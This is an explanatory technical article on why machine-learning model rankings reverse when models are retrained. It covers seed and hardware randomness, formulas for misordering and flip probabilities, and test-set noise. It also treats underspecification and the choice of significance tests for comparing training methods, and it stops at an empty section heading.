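# Why model rankings change when models are retrained, and how to compute the probability of each rank

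## Why can the order of models change when they are trained again?

To compare machine-learning models, researchers usually train each one, score it on a shared test and rank the models by score. But training a neural network involves random choices, so training the same network again on the same data gives somewhat different weights and a somewhat different score. If two models have similar scores, this difference can reverse their order.

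Suppose a team trains two image classifiers, A and B, twice with the same code and data. The first time, A labels 90.8% of the test images correctly and B labels 90.1%. The second time, A gets 90.2% and B gets 90.5%, so B ranks first. The order changed even though neither model became better or worse, because each score is one random draw from the range of scores that the model can produce.

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, found that the order of two published systems reversed when they were retrained. Both systems did named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 score (which combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct) of 91.21% for their system, against 90.94% for the system by Lample and colleagues, and concluded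 that theirs was a significant improvement. Reimers and Gurevych then trained the Ma and Hovy system 86 times and the Lample system 41 times, changing only the random numbers. The median scores were 90.64% and 90.81%, a reversal that a reader could not have known about from the two published scores alone. Luck in a single run may not fully explain it, since the reported 91.21% is higher than the best of the 86 reruns (91.00%). Choosing the best run to report, or a small difference in set-up, could also have contributed.

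A *model* here means an architecture or method together with its training procedure and data. A *run* trains a model once, with its own random choices, and produces a *trained copy*, which is a particular set of weights. Each trained copy has its own *score*. A *ranking* orders models by the scores of their trained copies, so it is a claim about models based on evidence from copies. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) makes the same distinction, calling the trained copy an "instance". It acknowledges that users may care more about the instance, since that is what they will run, but a scientific conclusion that holds for only one instance is very weak.

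A model's mean score is its average over all possible training runs, and people are usually referring to this mean when they call one model better than another. The *gap*, d, is the difference between two models' means. The *run-to-run standard deviation*, σ, is the spread of one model's scores around its mean. Whether the models' order changes when they are retrained depends on the size of d relative to σ.

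### The random choices in training

Computers get their random numbers from a generator, a procedure that turns one starting number into a long sequence that looks random. The starting number is the *seed*, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, lists what the sequence typically decides in a neural network: the initial weights, the units that dropout switches off, and the examples that go into each batch. With augmentation and the arithmetic of the hardware added, the main random choices are these:

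- Initial weights. Before training starts, the program fills the network with random numbers. Training then moves the weights step by step towards lower error, on a surface with many separate low points, and the starting place affects which of them the network reaches.
- Data order. The program shuffles the training examples and feeds them in small batches. Every batch shifts the weights a little, so a different order means a different path.
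- Dropout and augmentation. Dropout disables a random selection of units at each step, to stop the network from leaning on any one of them. Augmentation alters the training examples at random, for instance by cropping or flipping images.
- Hardware arithmetic. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result, as *Verde* (2025) explains in detail. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one execution to the next. The seed has no control over this.

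A discrepancy in the sixteenth digit can change a model's performance because training runs for many thousands of steps, and each step starts from the result of the last. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount that the machine could represent and got substantially different performance. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) cites this result, along with the finding that the various sources of randomness all have similar effects on the outcome.

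Some random or arbitrary choices are made outside training itself. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) also counts the sampling of the training data and the search for good hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the developer picks before training) as sources of variation. A value of σ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what varied between the runs. Coakley and Gundersen, for example, changed only the seed and held the hardware and software fixed, so their spreads measure only the variation caused by the seed.

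*Test-set noise* is the part of a score that depends on which items happened to be in the test. Those items stay the same when models are retrained and scored on the same test. The error bar usually reported with a benchmark score covers only test-set noise, which can be smaller than the variation from training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation from training was roughly twice the sampling error of the 1,000-item test.

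### What a fixed seed does and does not settle

When a result doesn't repeat, the usual remedy is to fix the random seed at an arbitrary value. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), users of PyTorch, a common training library, can make training repeatable on one platform and one release if they manage the seeds and choose deterministic settings. They have no guarantee of bit-identical results on a different type of GPU or with a different version of the library. The US Software Engineering Institute regards the irreproducibility of machine learning as mostly well-understood engineering problems.

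Fixing the seed does not help show whether model A is better than model B, though it may well make the code return the same number each time. Suppose A would beat B under 76 of 100 seeds. Someone who picks one of those 100 seeds at random and keeps it has a 24% chance of picking one under which B wins. B would then win every time anyone runs the code, because every repeat is identical. As Reimers and Gurevych point out, there is no justification for choosing one seed value over another. In their 2019 paper, Bouthillier and colleagues distinguish *methods reproducibility*, where the same code gives the same results, from *inferential reproducibility*, where a different experimental set-up supports the same conclusion. A fixed seed helps with methods reproducibility, but it can damage inferential reproducibility by hiding a source of variation from the person who draws the conclusion.

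Developers can go further and remove the seed. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) sets the initial weights with mathematical formulas instead of random draws, and uses a deterministic batch order and deterministic GPU operations, so every run yields identical weights. But the developer still has to make an arbitrary choice among several families of formulas and very many batch orders, and another reasonable choice might have ranked the models differently.

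Two models can still swap places when a developer trains each under several seeds and keeps the copy that does best on validation data (examples held back for such choices). Bethard recommends this selection for developers who want the best possible trained copy, treating the seed as one more hyperparameter. Bethard therefore objects to comparing models across seeds, because the spread over all seeds mostly describes copies that nobody would use. The objection is fair, but "train under ten seeds and keep the best" is itself a training procedure. Its result depends on which ten seeds are used, so it has its own run-to-run standard deviation. Selecting on validation data also doesn't always remove much of the luck. For the Lample system, Reimers and Gurevych found a rank correlation of only 0.229 between validation and test scores.

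### How often one round gets two models wrong

Suppose that A's mean score is higher than B's by d, that both models' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and that the runs are independent. We can then compute the probability that B scores higher than A in a single run of each model in three steps.

1. The difference between the two scores, A minus B, has mean d.
2. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the difference has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2.
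3. B comes out ahead when the difference falls below zero. Zero lies d/(σ√2) standard deviations below the mean of the difference.

The *misordering probability* is therefore

p = Φ(−d/(σ√2)),

where Φ(z) stands for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose model A has a true mean of 90.5% and model B has a true mean of 90.0%, with σ = 0.5 points for both. The difference between their scores, A − B, has a mean of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of about 0.71 points. Zero is 0.71 standard deviations below that mean, so the weaker model, B, ranks first in Φ(−0.71) ≈ 24% of rounds.

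The *flip probability* is the chance that two independent rounds put the models in opposite orders. This happens when the first round is right and the second is wrong, or the reverse. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the flip probability is 2p(1 − p). In the example, this is 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or about 36%.

| Gap d, in units of σ | One round misorders the pair | Two rounds disagree |
|---|---|---|
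| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 46% |
| 1 | 24% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 25% |
| 2 | 8% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 3.3% |

The misordering probability depends only on the ratio d/σ. A half-point lead is much more likely to survive retraining if σ is 0.1 than if σ is 1. The gap has to reach 2.3σ for the misordering probability to fall to 5%, and 3.3σ for it to fall to 1%.

The flip probability is easy to confuse with the misordering probability. An experimenter can count flips by training twice and comparing, but cannot count misorderings without knowing the true means. For any real gap between the means, the flip probability is larger, and it approaches twice the misordering probability when both are small. If two models swap places in a third of repeated comparisons, a single round orders them incorrectly about 21% of the time.

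The misordering formula is much older than neural networks. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered an observer who repeatedly judges which of two handwriting samples is better. The perceived quality of each sample fluctuates, so the verdict can change. In the simplest case, the fluctuations are independent and equally large, and Thurstone's equation gives the distance between the samples as √2 times the normal deviate of the proportion of judgments favouring one of them. This is the same formula solved for d.

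Thurstone's general version also covers unequal spreads and correlated fluctuations, both of which matter here. When the spreads are unequal, √(σ_A² + σ_B²) replaces σ√2. The two named-entity systems had standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.18 points, and their medians differed by 0.17. If we use the medians as the means, the Ma and Hovy system would score higher in about 28% of comparisons between single runs, and two such comparisons would give opposite rankings about 41% of the time.

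If the two models' scores have a positive correlation r, the variance of their difference shrinks to σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B. In the example with d = σ = 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the misordering probability from 24% to 16%, because random variation that affects both scores in the same way cancels out of the difference. Using the same seed for both models is unlikely to produce this correlation when their architectures differ, because the same random numbers fill weights that play different roles. Training both models with the same batch order might produce some correlation, but one would have to measure it.

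In the 2021 study, Bouthillier and colleagues write P(A > B) for the chance that A beats B in one run, which is 1 − p when A has the higher mean. They propose that a difference should count as meaningful only if it is statistically significant and P(A > B) reaches a threshold, for which they suggest 0.75. Under the normal formula, that threshold corresponds to a gap of about 0.95σ. The worked example, with 76%, is just above it.

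Bouthillier and colleagues found that the bell curve suited the fluctuations in their five case studies. But when Coakley and Gundersen collected 100 scores for each of 122 combinations of model and task, a standard test rejected normality for 12 of the 28 distributions from image classification and 59 of the 94 from time-series forecasting. Of the 39 strong departures from normality, 37 came from forecasting, where unusually bad runs were also nearly three times as common as in image classification. The formula looks like a decent approximation for image classifiers and a rougher one for forecasting models.

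The expression 2p(1 − p) holds for scores of any distribution, as long as the rounds are independent and there are no ties. The formula that gives p from d and σ assumes normal scores, so it can be wrong when they aren't normal. Suppose one model scores 90% in four runs out of five and 85% in the fifth, and another scores 89.5% every time. The second model has the higher mean, 89.5% against 89%, but it scores lower in four out of five single-run comparisons. The misordering probability is therefore 80%, which the normal formula can never produce.

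### From a pair to a leaderboard

On a leaderboard, some pairs of models are far apart and others nearly tied, so the misordering probability varies from pair to pair. To get an average, we can assume that the models' true means are normally distributed with standard deviation τ and that every model has the same σ. For two models picked at random, the true gap then has standard deviation τ√2, and the noise in the observed difference has standard deviation σ√2.

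A picture gives the answer without any integration. Divide the true gap and the noise each by its own standard deviation and use the results as the two coordinates of a point. Both are independent standard normal variables, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The round misorders the pair when the noise has the opposite sign to the true gap and is large enough to outweigh it. The directions for which this happens form two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(σ/τ). Their share of the full circle, and hence the chance that one round misorders a random pair, is

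arctan(σ/τ)/π.

For two rounds of training, the thing to compare is the observed difference in one round with the observed difference in the other. They contain the same true gap and separate noise, so their correlation is ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). Sheppard's theorem, which appears in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), gives the chance that two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ are both positive as ¼(1 + (2/π) arcsin ρ). By symmetry they are both negative equally often. The rounds disagree in the remaining cases, and the average flip probability f works out as

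f = arccos(τ²/(τ² + σ²))/π.

When σ equals τ, retraining moves a model about as much as models differ from one another. Then arctan(1) is π/4 and arccos(½) is π/3, so one round misorders one pair in four, and two rounds disagree on one pair in three. Ten models form 45 pairs, so on average a single ranking has about 11 pairs in the wrong order, and a second ranking reverses 15 pairs from the first.

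Putting the average of 25% into 2p(1 − p) would have given 37.5% instead of 33.3%, because the pairs are not alike. Well-separated pairs hardly ever flip, nearly tied pairs flip at most half the time, and the mixture flips less often than if every pair had a 25% chance of being misordered.

The standard summary of how well two rankings agree is Kendall's rank correlation. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of all pairs. Identical rankings get 1, exactly reversed ones get −1, and unrelated ones average 0. (The usual symbol for it is also τ, which here stands for the spread of the true means.) Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, show that without ties it equals twice the share of pairs in agreement, minus one. The share in agreement between two rounds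 is on average 1 − f, so the expected Kendall correlation is 2(1 − f) − 1, or

1 − 2f.

As a check, substituting the leaderboard formula for f turns this into (2/π) arcsin ρ, the expression *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives for Kendall's correlation between two normal variables.

| σ/τ | One round misorders a random pair | Two rounds disagree on it | Expected Kendall correlation between rounds |
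|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 4% | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 11% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 25% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 35% | 44% | 0.13 |

Two noisy rankings are less correlated with each other than either is with the order of the true means. When σ = τ, the correlation is 0.33 between two rounds and 0.5 between one round and the true order.

One can also read the table backwards, from a measured correlation to the ratio of σ to τ. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019), 32 randomly sampled network architectures were each trained under two seeds, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, which means that 26% of the pairs flipped. If the assumptions of normality hold, σ was about two thirds of τ, and each ranking had around 19% of the pairs in the wrong order. Retraining changed an architecture's accuracy by only 0.13 points on average, but the differences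 between architectures were equally small.

This is why crowded leaderboards are the least stable. A leaderboard can be crowded because its models perform about equally well, which makes τ small and moves every pair down the table, or because more models arrive within the same range. For example, if 11 models are evenly spaced 0.5 points apart across a range of 5 points, with σ = 0.5, each pair of neighbours has a misordering probability of 24%. With 51 models in the same range, the spacing shrinks to 0.1 points and that probability rises to 44%, even though σ is unchanged. Averaged over all pairs, the misordering probability rises only from about 6% to about 9%, because many pairs are now less than 0.5 points apart, whereas none were before. The increase is largest for neighbours, including the models in first and second place.

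Leaderboard scores tend to get closer together as a field matures, because each new entry improves only a little on the last. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that published improvements were of the same order of magnitude as the variance of the benchmarks. Closely related variants of one method are an extreme case. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a study of tools that break a neural network's internal activity into interpretable parts, the top-ranked variant changed between the three training seeds on 25 of 34 metrics. The same study uses only one seed for a second group of variants, on the grounds that these differ much more from each other. The formulas support that reasoning, but nobody has checked it for that group with repeated runs.

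Heineman and colleagues have evidence that the ratio of the spread between models to the noise matters more than either alone. They ranked 25 training datasets by the scores of small language models and checked how often pairs of datasets kept the same order in models with a billion parameters. Across benchmarks, this agreement correlated with the ratio (0.79), but not with the spread or the noise alone. Their experiment changes the size of the models as well as the random choices, so it is analogous to retraining but does not test it directly. They also measured noise from the last checkpoints of a single run instead of across seeds, but the two measures had a correlation of at least 0.9.

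A single correlation for a whole leaderboard can hide near-ties among the top models. Suppose a leaderboard has five new models with almost identical means, and five old models that are far below them and far apart from each other. Of the 45 pairs, 35 never change order. The ten pairs among the new models flip about half the time, so two rounds of training disagree on roughly five of the 45 pairs, and the Kendall correlation is about 0.78. The ranking looks fairly stable by this measure even though the order of the top five is close to chance.

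## What makes repeated runs differ, and is the difference real?

The size of σ shows how much runs differ, but not why they differ or what the differences mean. One trained copy can outscore another because it is better, or only because the test happened to contain more of the items it gets right. A leaderboard looks the same in both cases, but only a copy that is better will keep its lead on new data.

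### How a tiny difference grows

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They fixed every random choice and made the GPU operations repeatable, so the two runs should have been identical except for one deliberate change. In one network, they changed a single weight in the first layer by one bit, the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

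After one epoch (one pass through the training photographs), the two accuracies were 25.6% and 25.7%. After two epochs they were 31.1% and 33.5%, and after three 30.9% and 41.3%. The gap then narrowed, and at the end of training the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.1%. Networks with similar accuracy still classified many photographs differently. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment many times, copies that differed by a single bit at the start disagreed on 10.6% of the test photographs, and copies with entirely different random choices disagreed on 10.7%.

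The difference can grow because each training step starts from the result of the last. In a linear classifier, the runs still end in the same place because the error surface has only one low point. When Summers and Dinneen made one-bit changes to linear classifiers, no test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer brought back the variation, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, because the surface then has many low points and runs that follow nearby paths can end in different ones.

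They also trained 100 copies for each source of randomness, varying only that source. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points from the initial weights, 0.25 from data order, 0.23 from augmentation and 0.22 from GPU arithmetic. One-bit changes gave 0.21, and varying everything at once gave only 0.26. If the four sources contributed independently, their combined standard deviation would have been 0.47. It is lower because each source introduces a small initial difference, which training then amplifies. Fixing one source while leaving the others random therefore hardly reduces the standard deviation.

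Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated the result with a similar change, multiplying one weight by 1.001 before training. After 128 epochs, copies that differed only in that weight change disagreed on 5.14% of predictions, compared with 5.19% for copies with different seeds. In short training runs, the weight change caused clearly less disagreement than a new seed did.

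Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Butterfly Effect* how early in training a small disturbance must occur to make two runs diverge. They trained a network up to some step, made two copies, disturbed one, and trained both to the end with identical random choices. To see whether the copies had ended in the same low-error region, they measured how far the error rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Disturbing a single weight reliably separated the copies only if it happened early. Networks pre-trained on other data were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pre-training made some language models less stable. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, unlike in a textbook chaotic system.

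Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy varied almost as much when they kept training deterministic for the first 50 of 500 epochs. This only appears to conflict with the result of Kwok and colleagues, because Summers and Dinneen let randomness disturb the network at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed it only once.

### A case where hardware hardly matters

*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) reports a different pattern in the sources of variation for image generators. The researchers trained one generator 25 times with different training seeds and had each trained copy produce ten sets of images from different sampling seeds. They scored each set by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of 50,000 generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The average FID was 34.74. They then retrained the generator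 with all but one source of randomness fixed. This kind of model learns from images mixed with random noise, so it has an additional source of randomness in the fresh noise drawn at every training step.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of FID across runs |
|---|---|
| Initial weights, data order and training noise | 0.438 |
| Training noise only | 0.336 |
| Initial weights only | 0.294 |
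| Data order only | 0.221 |
| GPU arithmetic only | 0.047 |

The three seeded sources overlap here too, but less completely than in the classifier. If their contributions were separate, they would give 0.50, which is not far above the 0.44 that Dufour and colleagues observed.

The last row comes from 24 runs with the same seeds. Their weights still drifted apart, typically by 5–6% of their overall size, so rounding differences did produce different networks, but their FID scores barely differed. If each copy's score was an average over ten sets of images, as in the main experiment, random image sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the hardware would explain very little of the variation.

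In Summers and Dinneen's classifier, GPU arithmetic alone produced nearly the full variation. Perhaps rounding differences grow less in the generator, or perhaps they grow in directions that don't affect FID, which depends only on the statistics of a whole set of images. The two experiments differ in architecture, task and metric, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

Anyone who retrains this generator with the same seed will measure σ as about 0.05, whereas using new seeds would give 0.44. If two generators' mean FIDs differ by 0.15, one round of training would seem to misorder them about 1% of the time using the smaller σ, but 40% of the time using the larger one.

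### How much of a score depends on the test items?

Test-set noise is easy to calculate for a single score. If a trained copy would get a share p of all possible test items right, its accuracy on N randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points for a test of 1,000 items and 0.30 points for a test of 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many items.

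When two trained copies take the same test, much of this noise cancels out, because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores. Only the items that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. Let b be the share of items that only A gets right, and c the share that only B gets right. Each item then adds 1, −1 or 0 to A's lead. The mean is b − c, the mean of the squares is b + c, and the standard error of the difference is therefore

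√((b + c − (b − c)²)/N).

For example, suppose A scores 90.5% and B 90.0% on the same 10,000 items. Treating the two scores as independent would give their difference a standard error of 0.42 points. If A alone is right on 5.5% of items and B alone on 5.0%, the correct standard error is 0.32 points. If the two copies are more alike, so that A alone is right on 1.5% and B alone on 1.0%, it falls to 0.16 points, and the half-point lead is more than three standard errors. For small classifiers, 0.32 is more realistic, because even copies of one model disagreed on 10.7% of the photographs in Summers and Dinneen's experiment, including some that both got wrong.

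These formulas assume new items and the same two copies, whereas retraining gives new copies and the same items. But the two kinds of luck overlap, because copies of a model differ in which items they get right, and a fixed test can suit one copy better than another. Jordan proves that, on average over possible tests, the variance between runs splits almost exactly into two parts:

σ² ≈ σ_real² + v/N.

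Here σ_real is the standard deviation between runs that would remain if they were tested on unlimited fresh items of the same kind. v measures how much runs disagree about individual items. It is the average of e(1 − e) over all items, where e is the share of runs that get an item wrong. An item contributes nothing if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong, and it contributes the most if the runs split evenly.

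### Are the runs with higher scores better?

Large differences between seeds are easy to find. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a fast CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Training for longer reduced the standard deviation only slightly, to 0.20 points across 500 runs. Picard also fine-tuned three pre-trained networks with 50 seeds each on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points and the ranges about half a point, a difference many researchers would treat as a significant improvement.

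The range of 1.8 points is about what 10,000 draws from a bell curve with σ = 0.23 would produce, so it reflects the number of seeds more than anything special about the best seed. Picard still concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan's study tested that conclusion directly and found almost no intrinsic difference between seeds for standard image classifiers.

Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times for 64 epochs each. The mean accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation was 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and compared each run's scores on the two. If some runs were really better, those with high scores on one half would also tend to do well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best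 run on the first half was no better than average there.

The same pattern appears in individual photographs. In one pair, 36.2% of the copies got the first photograph right and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of copies should get both right, and 21.83% did. Assuming that results on all 10,000 photographs are independent, each with its own probability of being right, predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Jordan estimates σ_real, the standard deviation that would remain on an unlimited test, at 0.033 points. On this estimate, about 95% of the variance between runs would vanish on such a test. A thousand runs on ImageNet gave nearly the same σ_real, 0.034 points.

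Jordan also argues that this variation is unavoidable. Of the pictures that 35% of an image classifier's copies label "cat", for example, about 35% are cats, a regularity that Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2021. So the copies disagree on pictures that are ambiguous to the model. Jordan proves that with two classes this regularity makes v equal to half the error rate, so if σ_real is negligible, σ² is about the error rate divided by 2N. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 items, σ is 0.16 points. The formula fitted 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and it can be applied after only one run. The ordinary formula p(1 − p)/N would give about two and a half times too much variance for Jordan's classifier, because it treats every item as equally uncertain, although the classifier gets most items right in nearly every run.

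This means that a classifier's lucky run is usually no better than its unlucky ones, and that training many copies to keep the best one gains almost nothing. A ranking from single runs is still unreliable, because the scores vary by σ whatever the cause. A larger test helps because it shrinks v/N. Suppose two classifiers like Jordan's have mean accuracies 0.1 points apart. On 10,000 items, one round of training misorders them about 32% of the time. With 100,000 items, σ would fall from 0.149 to about 0.056, and the misordering probability would fall to about 11%.

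### When the copies do differ in quality

Jordan's own experiments include cases in which σ_real is large:

| Model and training | Standard deviation on the test (points) | Estimated σ_real (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The last two rows come from fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, 1,000 times at each size on a small paraphrase-recognition task. Fine-tuning BERT-large was known to be unstable, and some copies were clearly worse than others. In that case, training several copies and keeping the best on validation data does help. Jordan's result therefore holds for stable training that runs to completion, and claims about short or unstable runs need separate evidence.

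The image generator is also an exception. Retraining moved FID 3.2 times as much as resampling did (0.438 against 0.137), where resampling means drawing new images from the same trained copy, not drawing new test items. Each copy's score is an average over ten sets of images, so if all 25 copies were equally good, sampling luck would spread their scores by only about 0.04. The actual spread was ten times that, so copies of this generator do differ in FID, and generating more images from one copy would not reveal the difference. Scale does not solve the problem either, since the spread between seeds stayed at roughly 1–2% of the mean FID across four model sizes and at every checkpoint the study examined.

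However, a better FID may not mean visibly better images, because FID can respond to differences too small to see, as Dufour and colleagues point out. They also tuned guidance separately for each copy. Guidance controls how strongly the generator follows the requested class. After this tuning, eight of the 25 copies moved by at least five places in the ranking. So a copy's advantage, though real for one way of using the generator, may shrink or disappear when the generator is used differently.

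Fine-tuning a recent language model can also produce copies of different quality. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* measured noise using three runs, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test with a sampling error of ±3.4 points. The lowest-scoring run failed to answer in the requested format on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and scored about 20 points lower on logic questions. In another case from the same project, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 85% to 17%, because it answered "unknown" much more often. Jordan's coin flips don't describe this kind of error, because a single tendency affects hundreds of items at once. It would affect hundreds of new items too, so a larger test would not average it away.

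Three runs give little information about how often such failures happen. The estimated σ is 4.4 points, but its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. Some of the variation also came from how well the model followed a format, which matters to users but is not the reasoning ability that the test was meant to measure.

Even for a single metric, whether a seed that scores well on one test set also scores well on another can depend on the dataset. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) scored copies by the share of images for which a mathematical proof guarantees that no small change to the image will alter the label. The correlation between scores on two test sets was at least 0.97 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but as low as 0.31 on Mars Frost, a set of images of Mars. Once several copies exist, the split-half comparison can check this with little extra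 work.

### Why a significant difference may not survive retraining

Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained three published systems: one for prostate cancer in MRI scans (7 times), one for pancreatic cancer in CT scans (7 times) and one for judging lung nodules (10 times). Each retrained copy combined the outputs of 5 or 20 networks, which should already remove some of the variation due to chance. The best and worst copies of each system still differed by 1.7 to 3.8 points in the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a system separates patients with the disease from those without.

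Researchers often compare two such systems by *paired bootstrapping*. They repeatedly draw a new test set from the old one, with some patients appearing several times and others not at all, and compute the difference between the systems on each new set. If the difference rarely changes sign, they call it significant. Bosma and colleagues applied this to pairs of copies from the same method, where any claim that one method is better must be false. A sound test would find a significant difference at the 5% level in 5% of comparisons, but paired bootstrapping found one in 26 of 174, or 15%. At the 0.1% level, it found one in 1.7% of comparisons, 17 times the expected rate.

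The 15% is uncertain because the 174 comparisons include each pair twice, once in each direction, and come from only 24 copies. But 22,180 comparisons between the individual networks inside the ensembles gave a similar 16%.

This result also bears on Jordan's case. If copies of a method were equally good and differed only by independent luck on individual patients, the paired bootstrap would estimate the spread about right, and false alarms would stay near 5%. A rate of 15% suggests that the differences spread about 1.6 times as widely as the bootstrap assumes, if they follow a bell curve and the test is one-sided. The real differences between copies would then be somewhat larger than the differences due to luck with patients. So in many of the "false" findings, one copy may really have been better than the other, and would be better on new patients too. The error is to conclude that one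 *method* is better. A hospital can therefore use the paired bootstrap to choose between two finished systems, but a researcher can't use it to compare two methods.

The remedy that Bosma and colleagues recommend is a *permutation test* on the scores of several runs:

1. Train each method several times and compute the difference between the two average scores.
2. Shuffle the scores between the methods at random and compute the difference again.
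3. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the original one.

If the methods are equally good and equally variable, the labels on the scores are arbitrary, so the original difference should not stand out from those produced by shuffling the labels. For example, if three runs of A score 90.8, 90.6 and 90.5, and three runs of B score 90.4, 90.3 and 90.1, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two labeled groups of three. Only the original one puts A this far ahead, so the p-value is 1 in 20, or 5%. With two runs of each method, the lowest possible p-value is about 17%, and with one run of each it is 50%.

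Checking the test on real systems would have taken far too many training runs, so Bosma and colleagues simulated 30,000 comparisons between equally good methods, with ten runs each. The test found a difference at the 5% level in 4.7% of them. Its main drawback is the computing time it requires. They estimate that each method needs 5 to 10 training runs, and one run of the prostate or pancreas ensemble took about 180 GPU hours. The test also uses the same patients throughout, so its result applies to that test set, and more runs do not make up for an unrepresentative set of patients.

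### Why ties on familiar data can break on unfamiliar data

The patients in Bosma's three test sets came from different hospitals than those in the training sets. That may be one reason the copies differed so much, because runs tend to vary much more on data unlike the training data.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. On new sentences of the same kind as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, the copies scored between 0% and 66%.

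The copies differ because the training data don't settle which strategy a model learns. A model can learn how word order affects meaning, or it can learn a shortcut, which is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear there. The shortcut almost always works on ordinary examples, so training does little to favour either strategy, and the random choices determine how far each copy relies on the shortcut. The two strategies give different answers only on sentences that are rare in the training data. On those sentences, a whole class of answers changes together, as in the fine-tuned language model that stopped recognising true statements.

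D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and the standard test do not determine which of many equally good solutions a run will find. Later work, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found geometric evidence of this in McCoy's copies. The copies that used grammar and the copies that used the shortcut lay in separate low regions of the error surface.

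*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found the same contrast. Changing the initial weights or the data order did not affect accuracy on familiar data, but it commonly changed accuracy on unfamiliar data by at least 10 points, and by more than 90 in the most extreme case. Initial weights and data order had effects of about the same size.

Jordan's ImageNet classifiers show a milder version of this. On photographs like those in ImageNet, σ_real was 0.034 points. On three collections that differ from the training data, it was between 0.18 and 0.26, and highest on a collection of sketches. Copies that did well on sketches were no more likely to do well on ObjectNet, another of the three, so they were not better in general.

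A model's lead can therefore be stable on one kind of data and close to chance on another. Suppose one classifier's mean accuracy is 0.1 points higher than another's on both photographs and sketches, and both classifiers have Jordan's values of σ_real. Even with unlimited test images, training each classifier once would put them in the wrong order about 2% of the time on photographs and 39% on sketches.

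## How often do rankings reverse in practice?

In published experiments, retraining has reversed anywhere from almost none to about half of the comparisons between two models. The gap between the two models' scores, relative to σ, is a much better guide to how often their order reverses than their age or size, neither of which is a good guide. Few researchers count reversals directly, because that requires training every model at least twice, so some of the rates below are calculated from a few repeated runs.

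### Two experiments from 2019

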